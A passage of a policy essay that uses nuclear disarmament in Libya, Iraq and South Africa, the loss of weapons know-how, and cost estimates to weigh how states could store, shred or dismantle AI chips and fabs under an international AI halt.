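The United States removed the centrifuge equipment, the machine tools Libya had bought to make more centrifuges, and a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The weapon drawings went into secure storage in the United States and the United Kingdom, but Kelley and a French colleague first had one day to study them. The two inspectors worked out what equipment Libya would need to build the weapon and looked for it at about 20 sites, including missile factories, universities and explosives plants. They spent around 30 person-days in the field and found no attempt to build a weapon.

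The inspectors depended heavily on what Libya chose to show them. No government briefed them, and every site Libya declared was within about 100 kilometers of Tripoli. Arms Control Today reports that Libya admitted inspectors promptly but could not always document its account. Libya also refused to hand over government orders and financial papers, mainly, Kelley believes, to protect corrupt officials. According to Dawn's *Libya produced plutonium*, the IAEA listed Libya's earlier failures to declare that it had imported uranium hexafluoride and separated a little plutonium.

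Some material and equipment useful for a weapons program stayed in Libya. About 100 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore, was still in a warehouse in 2011. The missile factories had vacuum furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a weapon. The IAEA soon stopped inspecting those factories because they did not handle nuclear material, which Kelley considers a mistake.

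Libya would probably have needed many years to restart. After two decades of effort it had no working enrichment plant, and once its equipment was removed it had neither centrifuges nor the tools to make them. It would have had to find new suppliers while intelligence agencies were watching for that. South Africa had developed its own enrichment process, so its engineers could have repeated it without foreign help.

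A program bought abroad is also easier to check, because the sellers know what they delivered. A country that imports all its AI chips would be in Libya's position if it lost them and the sellers refused to replace them. The United States and China design their own chips, and China also makes some of them, so both would be better able to start again. The Libyan drawings show that sellers' records can be incomplete, however. A file given as a gift leaves no invoice, and inspectors could not tell whether Libya had handed over the only copy. They would have the same problem with model weights and chip designs.

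### Iraq and the weapons that nobody saw destroyed

By 1991 Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium with powerful magnets and with centrifuges, and had begun to design a weapon. It had never managed to make highly enriched uranium, though it had some in reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. An IAEA group called the Action Team handled the nuclear work. Iraq had to let inspectors go anywhere and question anyone.

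Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned only what the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material, with much help from American intelligence. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings for documents, and the Iraqis held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days before letting them leave with the papers. Iraq handed over many more documents in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons program, defected to Jordan.

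Bombing and the Action Team had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear facilities by the end of 1992. UNSCOM had expected inspections to last as little as 90 days, and inspectors feared they would have to leave before they finished, so they destroyed equipment before studying it properly. This included carbon-fiber centrifuge rotors that could have shown how far Iraqi designs had advanced. Inspectors also blew up a building and later had to ask Iraqi officials what it was for, but the officials replied only that the inspectors must have known when they destroyed it.

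Iraq created a worse problem that summer by secretly destroying many of the missiles and chemical and biological weapons it had been hiding, without keeping adequate records. When it later admitted this, it could not prove how much it had destroyed. Inspectors dug up fragments and tried to match them to what Iraq had imported or made, but they couldn't tell from the fragments how many weapons, if any, Iraq had kept. Iraq had largely disarmed but got little credit for it.

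Like Iraq, South Africa had destroyed weapons in secret, but governments believed its account. Inspectors could weigh South Africa's uranium and compare it with plant records, whereas Iraq had destroyed much of what they would have needed to measure. South Africa had also come forward voluntarily, while Iraq had been caught lying several times. Other governments might have accepted the remaining doubts if a friendlier government had destroyed weapons as Iraq did.

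Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and when they returned in late 2002 they found no sign that the nuclear program had restarted. American officials had claimed that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but the records of an Iraqi trading company indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, a large American intelligence team that searched the country afterwards, confirmed almost everything the Action Team had concluded about the nuclear program.

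Iraq still had machine tools, chemical plants and people with relevant experience. Inspectors had listed the machine tools by serial number and visited them often in the 1990s. Iraq said the staff had dispersed, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that the country's ability to restart the program had declined steadily since 1991. Iraq had no enrichment plants or weapons-grade uranium, so it would probably have needed years to make a bomb. It did not restart the program between 1998 and 2002, but this is weak evidence of how fast it could have done so, because sanctions were still in force and Iraq does not seem to have tried.

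### Does Libya's fate discourage disarmament?

Rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, after months of NATO air strikes against his forces. Many commentators have treated his death as proof that a government should not give up its weapons programs. Kelley replies that Libya never had a real nuclear weapons program, only a set of documents and no system for using them. Gaddafi therefore gave up nothing in 2003 that could have deterred NATO. Libya had achieved so little in 20 years that it might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept the program.

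This answers the claim about Libya, but Iraq is a harder case. In 2002 and 2003 its government cooperated with inspectors who were finding no nuclear program, and the United States still overthrew it. South Africa gave up actual bombs and nobody attacked it, but it was also ending apartheid and improving its relations with the West. A leader deciding whether to disarm would probably give more weight to relations with the West than to the quality of the inspections.

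The worry applies less strongly to an AI halt. Libya disarmed alone while much stronger countries kept their weapons. If the United States and China dismantled AI hardware together, both would lose the same capability. Smaller countries might still fear that the two had kept some of the hardware.

### Proving that nothing else exists

A baseline declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. VERTIC (2021) treats South Africa's first report to the IAEA as a baseline declaration, and says the agency assessed it for both correctness and completeness. Inspectors check correctness by visiting the listed sites and counting what is there. To check completeness, they have to rule out undeclared items. Before its experience in Iraq, the IAEA had mainly checked the material that states declared. Demetrius Perricos, who led inspections in Iraq and South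 Africa, recalls in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that his colleagues concluded afterwards that "correctness is not good enough".

The search for missing items has no clear end point. In Iraq, a dam engineer examined a construction site near Mosul that might have concealed nuclear work, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a rumored reactor. Neither search found anything. Informants claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards, but inspectors decided not to dig because the story contradicted everything else they knew. Even a long search can miss something. In 2014, several kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul, two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had none.

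The table lists what the three cases suggest an AI declaration should contain. The right-hand column is an inference.

| Content of the declaration | Experience behind it | Equivalent for an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ever produced, as well as what exists now | South Africa's plant records let inspectors check its uranium | Output of fabs and packaging plants, with sales, exports and failures |
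| Past destruction, with records and remains | Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed in 1991 | Scrapped chips, with serial numbers and evidence of shredding |
| Ordinary equipment that could serve the program | Libya's missile factories had suitable furnaces | Phone-chip fabs, spare switches and large collections of gaming cards |
| Suppliers and buyers | Foreign deliveries helped inspectors trace Iraq's centrifuge program | Invoices from chipmakers, memory makers and ASML |
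| People who worked on the program | Iraq released hidden papers after Hussein Kamel defected | Engineers and managers whom inspectors can interview in private |

Every chip made must be in use, in storage, exported, broken or destroyed, so inspectors could draw up a balance like the one for South Africa's uranium. But an error of even 1 percent could hide enough chips to train a frontier model, so inspectors would need other ways of finding undeclared chips.

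The agreement would also need a rule for deciding when inspectors' questions are closed. Kelley says the United States pressed the Action Team as late as 2003 to declare some issues unsettled, though he describes them as minor and unlikely to be resolved. A rival could use similar doubts about chips to keep sanctions in place indefinitely. But if sanctions end too soon, inspectors lose their influence. Libya largely stopped cooperating once it could sell oil again, so an AI agreement might lift restrictions in stages as inspectors settled each part of the declaration.

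States should keep the evidence even after they have settled the main questions. In South Africa, the IAEA's team recommended destroying the program's remaining archive after three months, partly because it contained weapon designs. The agency then lost most of its records of the visits, and a clerk destroyed some that turned up later. The Action Team's reports from Iraq had gone to the five permanent members of the Security Council, so copies survived elsewhere. Parties to an AI halt could likewise store production records in several countries.

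IAEA inspectors understood South Africa's weapons program within about six months. Even with the country's cooperation, however, the agency took until 2010 to conclude formally that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. States that agreed to an AI halt would likewise have to set limits on chips and factories long before they could be confident in every declaration. They would therefore have to assume that each country had some hidden chips and include those chips when calculating rebuild time.

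## Can expert teams be dispersed so that their know-how is lost?

Inspectors took equipment and material out of Libya and Iraq, but the people in the weapons programs kept their skills. Chip engineers and AI researchers would also keep theirs after an AI halt. Governments could probably let some chipmaking skills decay by closing the factories and waiting a decade or more. Breaking up AI research teams would achieve much less, because much of what these teams know is published or stored in code.

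Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell". In the 1930s, a group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Other laboratories often still couldn't build one without hiring someone from Berkeley, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in an American intelligence journal.

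### The case that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would to some extent become "uninvented". A government that wanted them later would have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the documents. The version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) has the fullest evidence.

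The first bomb took far more practical work than physicists expected. Eugene Wigner told a colleague that building it would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1942 that three experienced men and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Within three years, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and make crucibles for molten plutonium. The two sociologists wrote in The Independent that technological skill proved as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

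American nuclear weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that in the late 1980s they still depended on personal judgment, even though they had computer programs of up to a million lines. They considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the explosive power measured in a test. One designer tried to write a classified textbook and found the subject "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of how many good American designers there were ranged from about 50 to 70.

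Countries that tried to copy earlier work also had to relearn much of it.

| Country | Help with weapon design | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
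| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

British planners hoped to avoid repeating the work of Los Alamos, and in 1944 they expected their atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master it. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos had written and still failed in its first three tests, though its deliberate choice of a different design makes this weaker evidence.

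### Objections to the argument

The times in the table include the years each country spent producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so they don't show how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that every foreign program's first test seems to have worked, which is hard to explain if tacit knowledge matters as much as the strongest version of their argument requires. The designers they interviewed had reason to emphasize judgment, since many opposed a ban on testing. These designers also worked on compact, advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than a crude bomb does.

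A later program would start with other advantages. Its leaders would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches work, and its engineers could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry. Machines can also replace skill. When laboratories began copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each needed a technician with "golden hands". Now they buy a machine for it. But Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its weapons program and was still short of skilled people in 1991.

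Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise compare it to friction. They think other countries might detect a new weapons program before it succeeded if it began after a long enough break, and that this is most likely if the program also had to produce its uranium or plutonium from scratch.

### How long it took to make Fogbank again

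The United States lost some of its weapons know-how by accident. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The government made it in the 1980s, kept few records, stopped production in the 1990s and then dismantled the plant, except for a pilot line that had made small test batches. When the government began refurbishing the W76 in 2000, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

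The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and allowed two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In a statement published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Recovering from the loss took about eight years, only about two of them after the plant opened. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

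GAO blamed much of the delay on management. The construction schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed about safety rules, and NNSA didn't use the pilot line as planned. The relearning itself therefore probably took closer to two years than eight. NNSA eventually recovered the skill completely, and says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original.

NNSA had a similar problem with the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic that NNSA no longer manufactured. It tried to develop a substitute, which added $11 million to the program's cost, but couldn't make one that met the requirements. After the military dropped a requirement that the old plastic couldn't meet, NNSA took the plastic it needed from bombs it was dismantling. A state with hidden chips or an old lithography machine could likewise use them instead of relearning how to make them.

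### Chipmaking teams

The know-how behind advanced chips is spread across several companies, including Zeiss, ASML and TSMC, and a single engineer could probably reproduce only a small part of it from memory. A state that hired 50 former employees of one company would still lack the know-how of the other companies.

The delay from dispersing a team depends on which machines survive. With its old staff, an idle fab might produce chips again in 6 to 12 months. If the staff had been gone for ten years, their successors would have to relearn hundreds of steps. Relearning how to make Fogbank, a single material, took two years, so a fab could plausibly take longer, although groups could relearn different steps at the same time.

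Dispersal would add less delay if the EUV tools and their makers were gone too. The estimate of a decade or more for recreating EUV lithography already includes training engineers, who would learn as they developed the machines. Dispersal would mainly keep the state from saving time by hiring experienced engineers, as China's EUV team did when it hired former ASML engineers.

Chipmaking skills fade only if people stop using them. A fab that switched from AI chips to phone chips would keep its engineers in practice, so governments that wanted these skills to decay would have to close the advanced fabs altogether. They would also have to wait, because for the first few years most of the engineers would still remember their work and a government could call them back.

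### AI research teams

AI researchers have tacit knowledge too. They learn which small experiments are likely to work at large scale, and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. But they can test an idea by running code, which is much faster than testing a warhead. Nobody could have spent decades learning to build today's models, either. Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that only five years earlier, AI systems couldn't hold a conversation. A new team with published methods and enough chips might therefore need only a year or two to catch up.

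Retraining researchers might not lengthen the rebuild. If a state needed three years to get new chips, its researchers could spend those years practicing on a small cluster. Removing the chips would do more to erode the skills needed for very large training runs, because nobody could practice them.

Enough experts for a secret project would probably remain for a long time. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Suppose there are 10,000, a secret project needs 200, a tenth of those remaining lose their skills each year, and nobody new is trained. After 20 years, about 1,200 would be left worldwide. A country that started with 1,000 of them would fall below 200 after about 15 years.

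### AI models as stored expertise

AI models could preserve some of the expertise that dispersal is meant to destroy. Nuclear weapons programs show why earlier software didn't do this well. During a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958, designers relied more on their computer programs but couldn't check the results against a nuclear explosion. One designer recalled that young colleagues "really believe" the calculations once the experienced people have left. Code for training an AI model is easier to check, because someone can run it on a small scale.

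Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some major technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial share of their code. A state that kept a capable model could use it to write training code, find faults and teach new staff. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would leave today's models in use, and so would keep part of the researchers' expertise available. Deleting the strongest models would remove some of that expertise, but not the part held in models whose weights have been published.

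Models would probably help less with physical skills that nobody has recorded. When workers prepared metal surfaces for bonding in the W84 warhead, the human eye was better than any instrument at detecting when the surface was clean. Before closing, a chip company could try to save such skills by filming its technicians and recording their explanations of their decisions. An AI model trained on those recordings might guide new technicians, though nobody appears to have shown that this would work for a whole fab.

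### Ways to break up a team

Governments could combine several measures. The entries in the table are inferences.

| Measure | Effect on know-how | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the organization | Teams separate and shared routines fade | Offices, payrolls and equipment | Staff can regroup elsewhere |
| Ban certain research | People get out of practice | Publications, computer use and projects | Banned work can resemble permitted work |
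| Pay experts to do other work | They have less reason to sell their skills | Grants, results and visits to laboratories | Related work may keep their skills fresh |
| Interview experts | No direct effect | Whether people's accounts agree | People may lie or be afraid to talk |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on research bans and would use interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect violations. They describe the bans as narrowly targeted, so researchers could presumably keep working together on other subjects. The draft is meant to stop the banned research, and any loss of skill would be a side effect.

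Interviewing everyone would be manageable, since 34 pairs of inspectors could see 20,000 people a year if each pair held three interviews a day for 200 days. But the inspectors would first need a list of whom to interview, and a government running a secret project would leave the project's staff off it. Researchers living under that government may also be unable to speak freely.

### What happened to Soviet weapons scientists

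After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. A similar center opened in Kyiv soon after. Over the next two decades, the centers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on civilian research projects that employed tens of thousands of scientists, many of them part-time. Russia left the Moscow center in 2015.

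Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing. This suggests that the grants helped, although the survey measured what scientists said they would consider, not what they did.

At least one expert apparently went abroad. According to Dennis, Iran seems to have brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators, despite American programs meant to prevent such recruitment. But it may have been rare. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states would get their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet scientists.

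The centers tried to keep scientists employed at home, so they did more to prevent dispersal than to promote it. Many of the scientists continued to work at their old institutes, where they could maintain their skills and stay with their colleagues. An AI agreement would face a similar conflict. A government that closed a chip company and left its engineers unemployed would break up the team but give them a reason to work for someone else. If it paid them to do related research together, it would know where they were, but they would retain more of their know-how.

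### What it would cost and whether anyone could check

Other states can confirm that an engineer has changed jobs, but they can't check what the engineer still remembers. A state that wanted to be able to restart could also preserve its know-how, as nuclear weapons laboratories do openly. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine how it preserves weapons knowledge and is changing the way it teaches that knowledge. An AI agreement could forbid such programs, but a few retired engineers teaching a class would be hard to detect.

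Dispersal would also restrict people who had done nothing wrong. A ban could stop them from working in their field, publishing or teaching, and a government might limit their travel to keep them from taking jobs abroad. Polanyi developed his ideas about tacit knowledge partly because he opposed state control of science. He thought such knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, so scientists should govern their own work. Because the knowledge is personal, a ban would also be hard to enforce without intrusive monitoring.

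Dispersing expert teams would also set back science outside frontier AI. Chip engineers make processors for medical equipment and scientific computers, and machine learning researchers work on drug discovery and weather forecasting. Some of these researchers would be needed to make AI safe, so scattering them could prolong a halt that is meant to last until alignment research succeeds.

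## Which combination buys the most warning for its cost?

Shredding chips adds little rebuild time if fabs can replace them, and closing fabs adds little if a state still has enough chips for a training run. Governments would therefore have to compare whole packages of measures.

In every row of the table, a state has kept a data center and wants to use 100,000 H100-equivalents to repeat the largest published training run. It needs two months to install the chips and two months to train the model. In the rows where AI chip production has stopped, fabs still make other products. Full dismantling removes chips, fabs, EUV tools, immersion DUV machines and expert teams.

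| Package | Rebuild time | Warning time | Direct cost | Benefits forgone | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stored under seal | 3–5 months (estimated) | 2–4 months (guessed) | $5 billion to move them (guessed) | At least $100–200 billion a year (estimated) | Easy while inspectors have access (guessed) |
| Chips shredded, fabs running | 4–6 months (estimated) | 1–5 months (guessed) | $590 billion (estimated) | The same at first, less if states permit new chips (guessed) | Shredding easy, new chips harder to follow (guessed) |
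| Chips shredded, AI production stopped | 7–12 months (estimated) | 4–11 months (guessed) | $590 billion, plus lost chip sales (estimated) | At least $100–200 billion a year (estimated) | Needs inspectors inside fabs and packaging plants (guessed) |
| Full dismantling | 10–20 years (guessed) | 5–19 years (guessed) | $670–700 billion, plus buildings and DUV machines (estimated) | The same, plus most advanced phone and computer chips (guessed) | Tools easy, spare parts and know-how hard (guessed) |

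Nobody has tried any of these packages, so every entry is an estimate. The warning times are based on the assumption that other states notice broken seals within a month, new chip orders or production within three months, and a secret lithography program within five years. The moving cost is based on an assumed $1,000 per eight-chip server.

Shredding chips while fabs keep making new ones could give less warning than storing them. Cameras would show a sealed warehouse being opened the day it happened, but a purchase of new chips would look like ordinary trade until someone traced the delivery.

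Not counting lost services, each month of warning costs about $1 billion to $3 billion with storage, $3 billion to $12 billion with full dismantling, and $50 billion to $150 billion with shredding chips and stopping AI production. Full dismantling costs less per month than shredding because lithography tools cost much less than the world's AI chips but take far longer to replace. A government that had already shredded its chips would gain most of its warning by destroying the last $100 billion or so of equipment, provided inspectors had found nearly all the chips.

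### When further destruction stops adding warning

Suppose a state quits an agreement under which everyone has fully dismantled their AI hardware. If it has no hidden chips, it might need ten years to recreate the lithography machines, equip a fab and make 100,000 chips. It installs them by month 122 and finishes training in month 124. If others discover the program in month 24, they have 100 months of warning.

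Now suppose the state has hidden 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the world's 43 million. It installs 100,000 of them by month 2 and finishes training in month 4, no later than if the agreement had only put its chips in storage. If others notice the building's power use in month 3, they have one month of warning, and destroying every fab and lithography machine has not lengthened it.

Using all 430,000 chips wouldn't speed this up, because installing them would take longer. But if the state had kept them installed, it could train the model in two weeks. A state that hid 1 percent of only its own chips might have fewer. China, for example, has about a tenth of the world's stock, so it would have 43,000 and need a little over five months.

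A state could hide chips without taking any out of service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The other 4 million were in transit, in warehouses or waiting for installation. Diverting a twentieth of those would hide 1 percent of all the chips sold.

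The next table shows how many hidden chips a state would need to rebuild frontier AI as soon as it could by making new chips, assuming that algorithms stop improving.

| Rebuild time using new chips | Hidden chips that would finish as soon | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 48,000 | 0.11 percent |
| 9 months | 22,000 | 0.05 percent |
| 10 years | 1,600 | 0.004 percent |

If a state has more hidden chips than the middle column shows, lengthening the rebuild further adds no warning before its first prohibited model. Inspectors could hardly rule out a stock of 1,600 chips, so the full decade of rebuild time is probably unachievable. Better algorithms would lower these numbers.

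The result is less bleak if the missing chips belong to many owners. If 200 companies held equal shares of the missing 1 percent, each would have about 2,200 chips. Closing the fabs would also prevent a cheating state from replacing broken chips or building a much larger cluster for its second model.

### Who would bear the cost?

The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that the largest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centers would be almost $1 trillion. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts more than 3,000 data centers planned or under construction in the United States. All four packages would stop much of this spending, because companies have little reason to build data centers for chips they can't use. Much of the initial economic shock would therefore come from the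 halt itself, whether crews stored the chips or shredded them.

The loss to society is the value of the AI services, which may be much higher than the minimum in the table. The spending is not lost, since workers, electricity and money could eventually go to other uses. The $590 billion overlaps with the yearly figures, because a chip's value comes from the services it can provide. Shredding a chip that would otherwise have stayed in a warehouse permanently adds little to the cost.

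Compensation would determine whether the government or the owners of AI chips bear the loss. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes, usually at market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers movable goods. A ban may cost the government less. It paid nothing when it required owners of bump stocks, which let rifles fire faster, to destroy or surrender them by March 2019, and a federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation. Congress might likewise outlaw AI chips instead of seizing them, but their owners would have far more money at stake and would almost certainly sue.

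Storing the chips could also become expensive, because courts often award a fair rent when a government takes property temporarily. Rent that covered the chips' loss of value would be $100 billion to $200 billion a year, and after three to six years the government would have paid for them in full.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would receive about $420 billion of a $590 billion chip buyout, based on Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Paying so few recipients would simplify the paperwork but might be unpopular. Compensating shareholders for lost business would cost far more than buying the chips, since Nvidia alone was worth over $4 trillion at the end of 2025.

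Taiwan has the most to lose relative to its size. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, in an economy of roughly $800 billion. Its gross profit equaled about 6 percent of Taiwan's GDP. About half of the revenue came from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips. Stopping AI chip production would hurt TSMC badly, and full dismantling would close its most profitable plants.

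Many Taiwanese also hope that the world's need for TSMC's chips discourages a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Money can't replace that protection, so Taiwan might want a security guarantee, which the United States and China would probably find harder to agree on than an amount of compensation. Taiwan is also not a member of the United Nations, so it might have no vote on an agreement that closed its largest company's plants. South Korea and the Netherlands would suffer similar industrial losses but could negotiate for themselves.

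### Could states still answer cheating?

A state that has shredded its chips can't quickly restart its own program if a rival cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, each country complies partly because the other could restart if it detected cheating.

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up. If computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after two years would need only 5.74 months. The faster a follower can catch up, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the monitoring once catching up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

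The result depends strongly on how soon the leader can restart. If restarting takes two months, about as long as reinstalling chips from a warehouse, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.9. The same calculation shows that a delay of just over five months would make it unworkable from the start. A leader that shredded its chips while the follower kept its own could easily face a delay that long. If both had shredded their chips, the follower would also have to rebuild before it could catch up, which would give the leader more time.

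Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration, so the exact number of months means little. But the window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, and stopping chip production would remove most of that growth. This is a reason to stop production early, even if governments never destroy existing chips.

The threat to restart works only if a state would carry it out. When Gan assumes an unrestricted race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Someone who wants to destroy chips because AI is that dangerous could therefore argue that doing so only removes a threat states would never carry out. If the risk is lower, the threat is more credible, but a halt is also worth less.

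States that had destroyed their chips could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes. These might stop a factory that needs years to produce chips, but not a cluster that nobody can locate.

### Ending the halt

The value of being able to resume depends on how likely governments are to want to resume. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they will decide to use AI chips again after five years. If 5 percent of stored chips fail each year, about 77 percent would still work, and replacing those working chips at today's prices would cost around $460 billion. Shredding the stock therefore has an expected cost of about $90 billion, plus the services lost while factories make new chips. After full dismantling, governments would have to wait another decade or more to resume. Ten years without the services would cost at least $1 trillion to $2 trillion, which is an expected cost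 of at least $200 billion to $400 billion at the same one-in-five chance.

Governments would also have to agree on when the halt should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most explain only how a single member can leave. Finke then rates the accuracy of several conditions for relaxing an AI limit, meaning how well each one tracks whether the danger has fallen.

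| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies prepare to race when the limit expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Other members may dispute the reason |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone can stage an incident, and today's models reveal little about stronger ones |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is required can block it |
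| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts may disagree on what is enough |

Safety tests show why the last condition is hard to write. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limit based on the first result would have been premature.

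Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose the conditions. If members can't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is four months because builders have completed a frontier data center in about that time, and members should have time to stay ahead of a state that never joined.

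This schedule fits stored chips better than full dismantling. If a state kept its chips under seal during the four-month notice period and then needed another four months to reinstall them and train a model, others would have eight months of warning. After full dismantling, four months' notice would add almost nothing to the warning, and a five-year agreement could expire when its members were still ten years from making new AI chips.

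Some governments might refuse to sign for that reason. Finke argues that states are more willing to join when they have a plausible way out, especially if their view of the risks could change quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that even their milder halt would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and hurting financial markets.

Supporters of dismantling could reply that an easy exit defeats the purpose, since the agreement has to survive a change of government. They would be right if leaders are more likely to quit recklessly than to discover that the halt was a mistake. Finke wants a withdrawal clause mainly because some state outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave the clause out if there were no such state.

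### Keeping the hardware exposed

Plan A avoids most of these losses by keeping the chips in use at sites where a rival could destroy them. If the threat of destruction works, nobody has to carry it out, and the world keeps its AI services. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that the general downward trend in prices would soon more than offset any increase from this kind of chip regulation.

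The danger is that so much hardware would accumulate. Forethought calculates that computing power under Plan A would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, a burst of AI-driven progress that would otherwise take a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centers within that time.

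A country would also have to be willing to punish cheating. Under Plan A, fear of losing its own data centers in return could stop it, just as fear of retaliation restrains each country in a nuclear standoff. China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in active data centers, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that each country keeps out of the other's reach. If both countries' active data centers were destroyed, China would be far behind.

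Attacks on the cheating country's data centers would also have to destroy its fabs and robot factories, or it could soon build new data centers. Forethought expects leaders to hesitate before destroying so much of the economy, and considers letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centers could tempt a government to strike first or seize them during a false alarm. Dismantling at least spares leaders from having to decide whether to strike in a crisis.

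Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A, partly because plentiful hardware would let developers use large models whose reasoning people can read. But it leans toward banning new fabs and data centers at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that proved less safe, governments could add hardware later. A large buildout would be much harder to reverse, since its owners would resist destroying it.

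### An order of steps

That argument suggests starting with measures that governments can easily undo. Before destroying anything, they could declare their chips, seal those that permitted services don't need, stop making AI chips and freeze deliveries of EUV tools. They shouldn't wait for trust to improve before stopping production, because every month of output adds chips that inspectors have to find.

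The United States and China could then shred their chips in matched stages, but shredding equal percentages would make them feel safer than they were. The United States has about 31 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.3 million, if their shares of past sales still hold. After each had shredded 90 percent, the United States would have 3.1 million left and China 430,000, both more than enough for a frontier training run. Nearly all the added warning would come from shredding the last few percent, which is also when each country would be most tempted to hold some back. They could move those remaining chips to a third country and shred them all on the same day.

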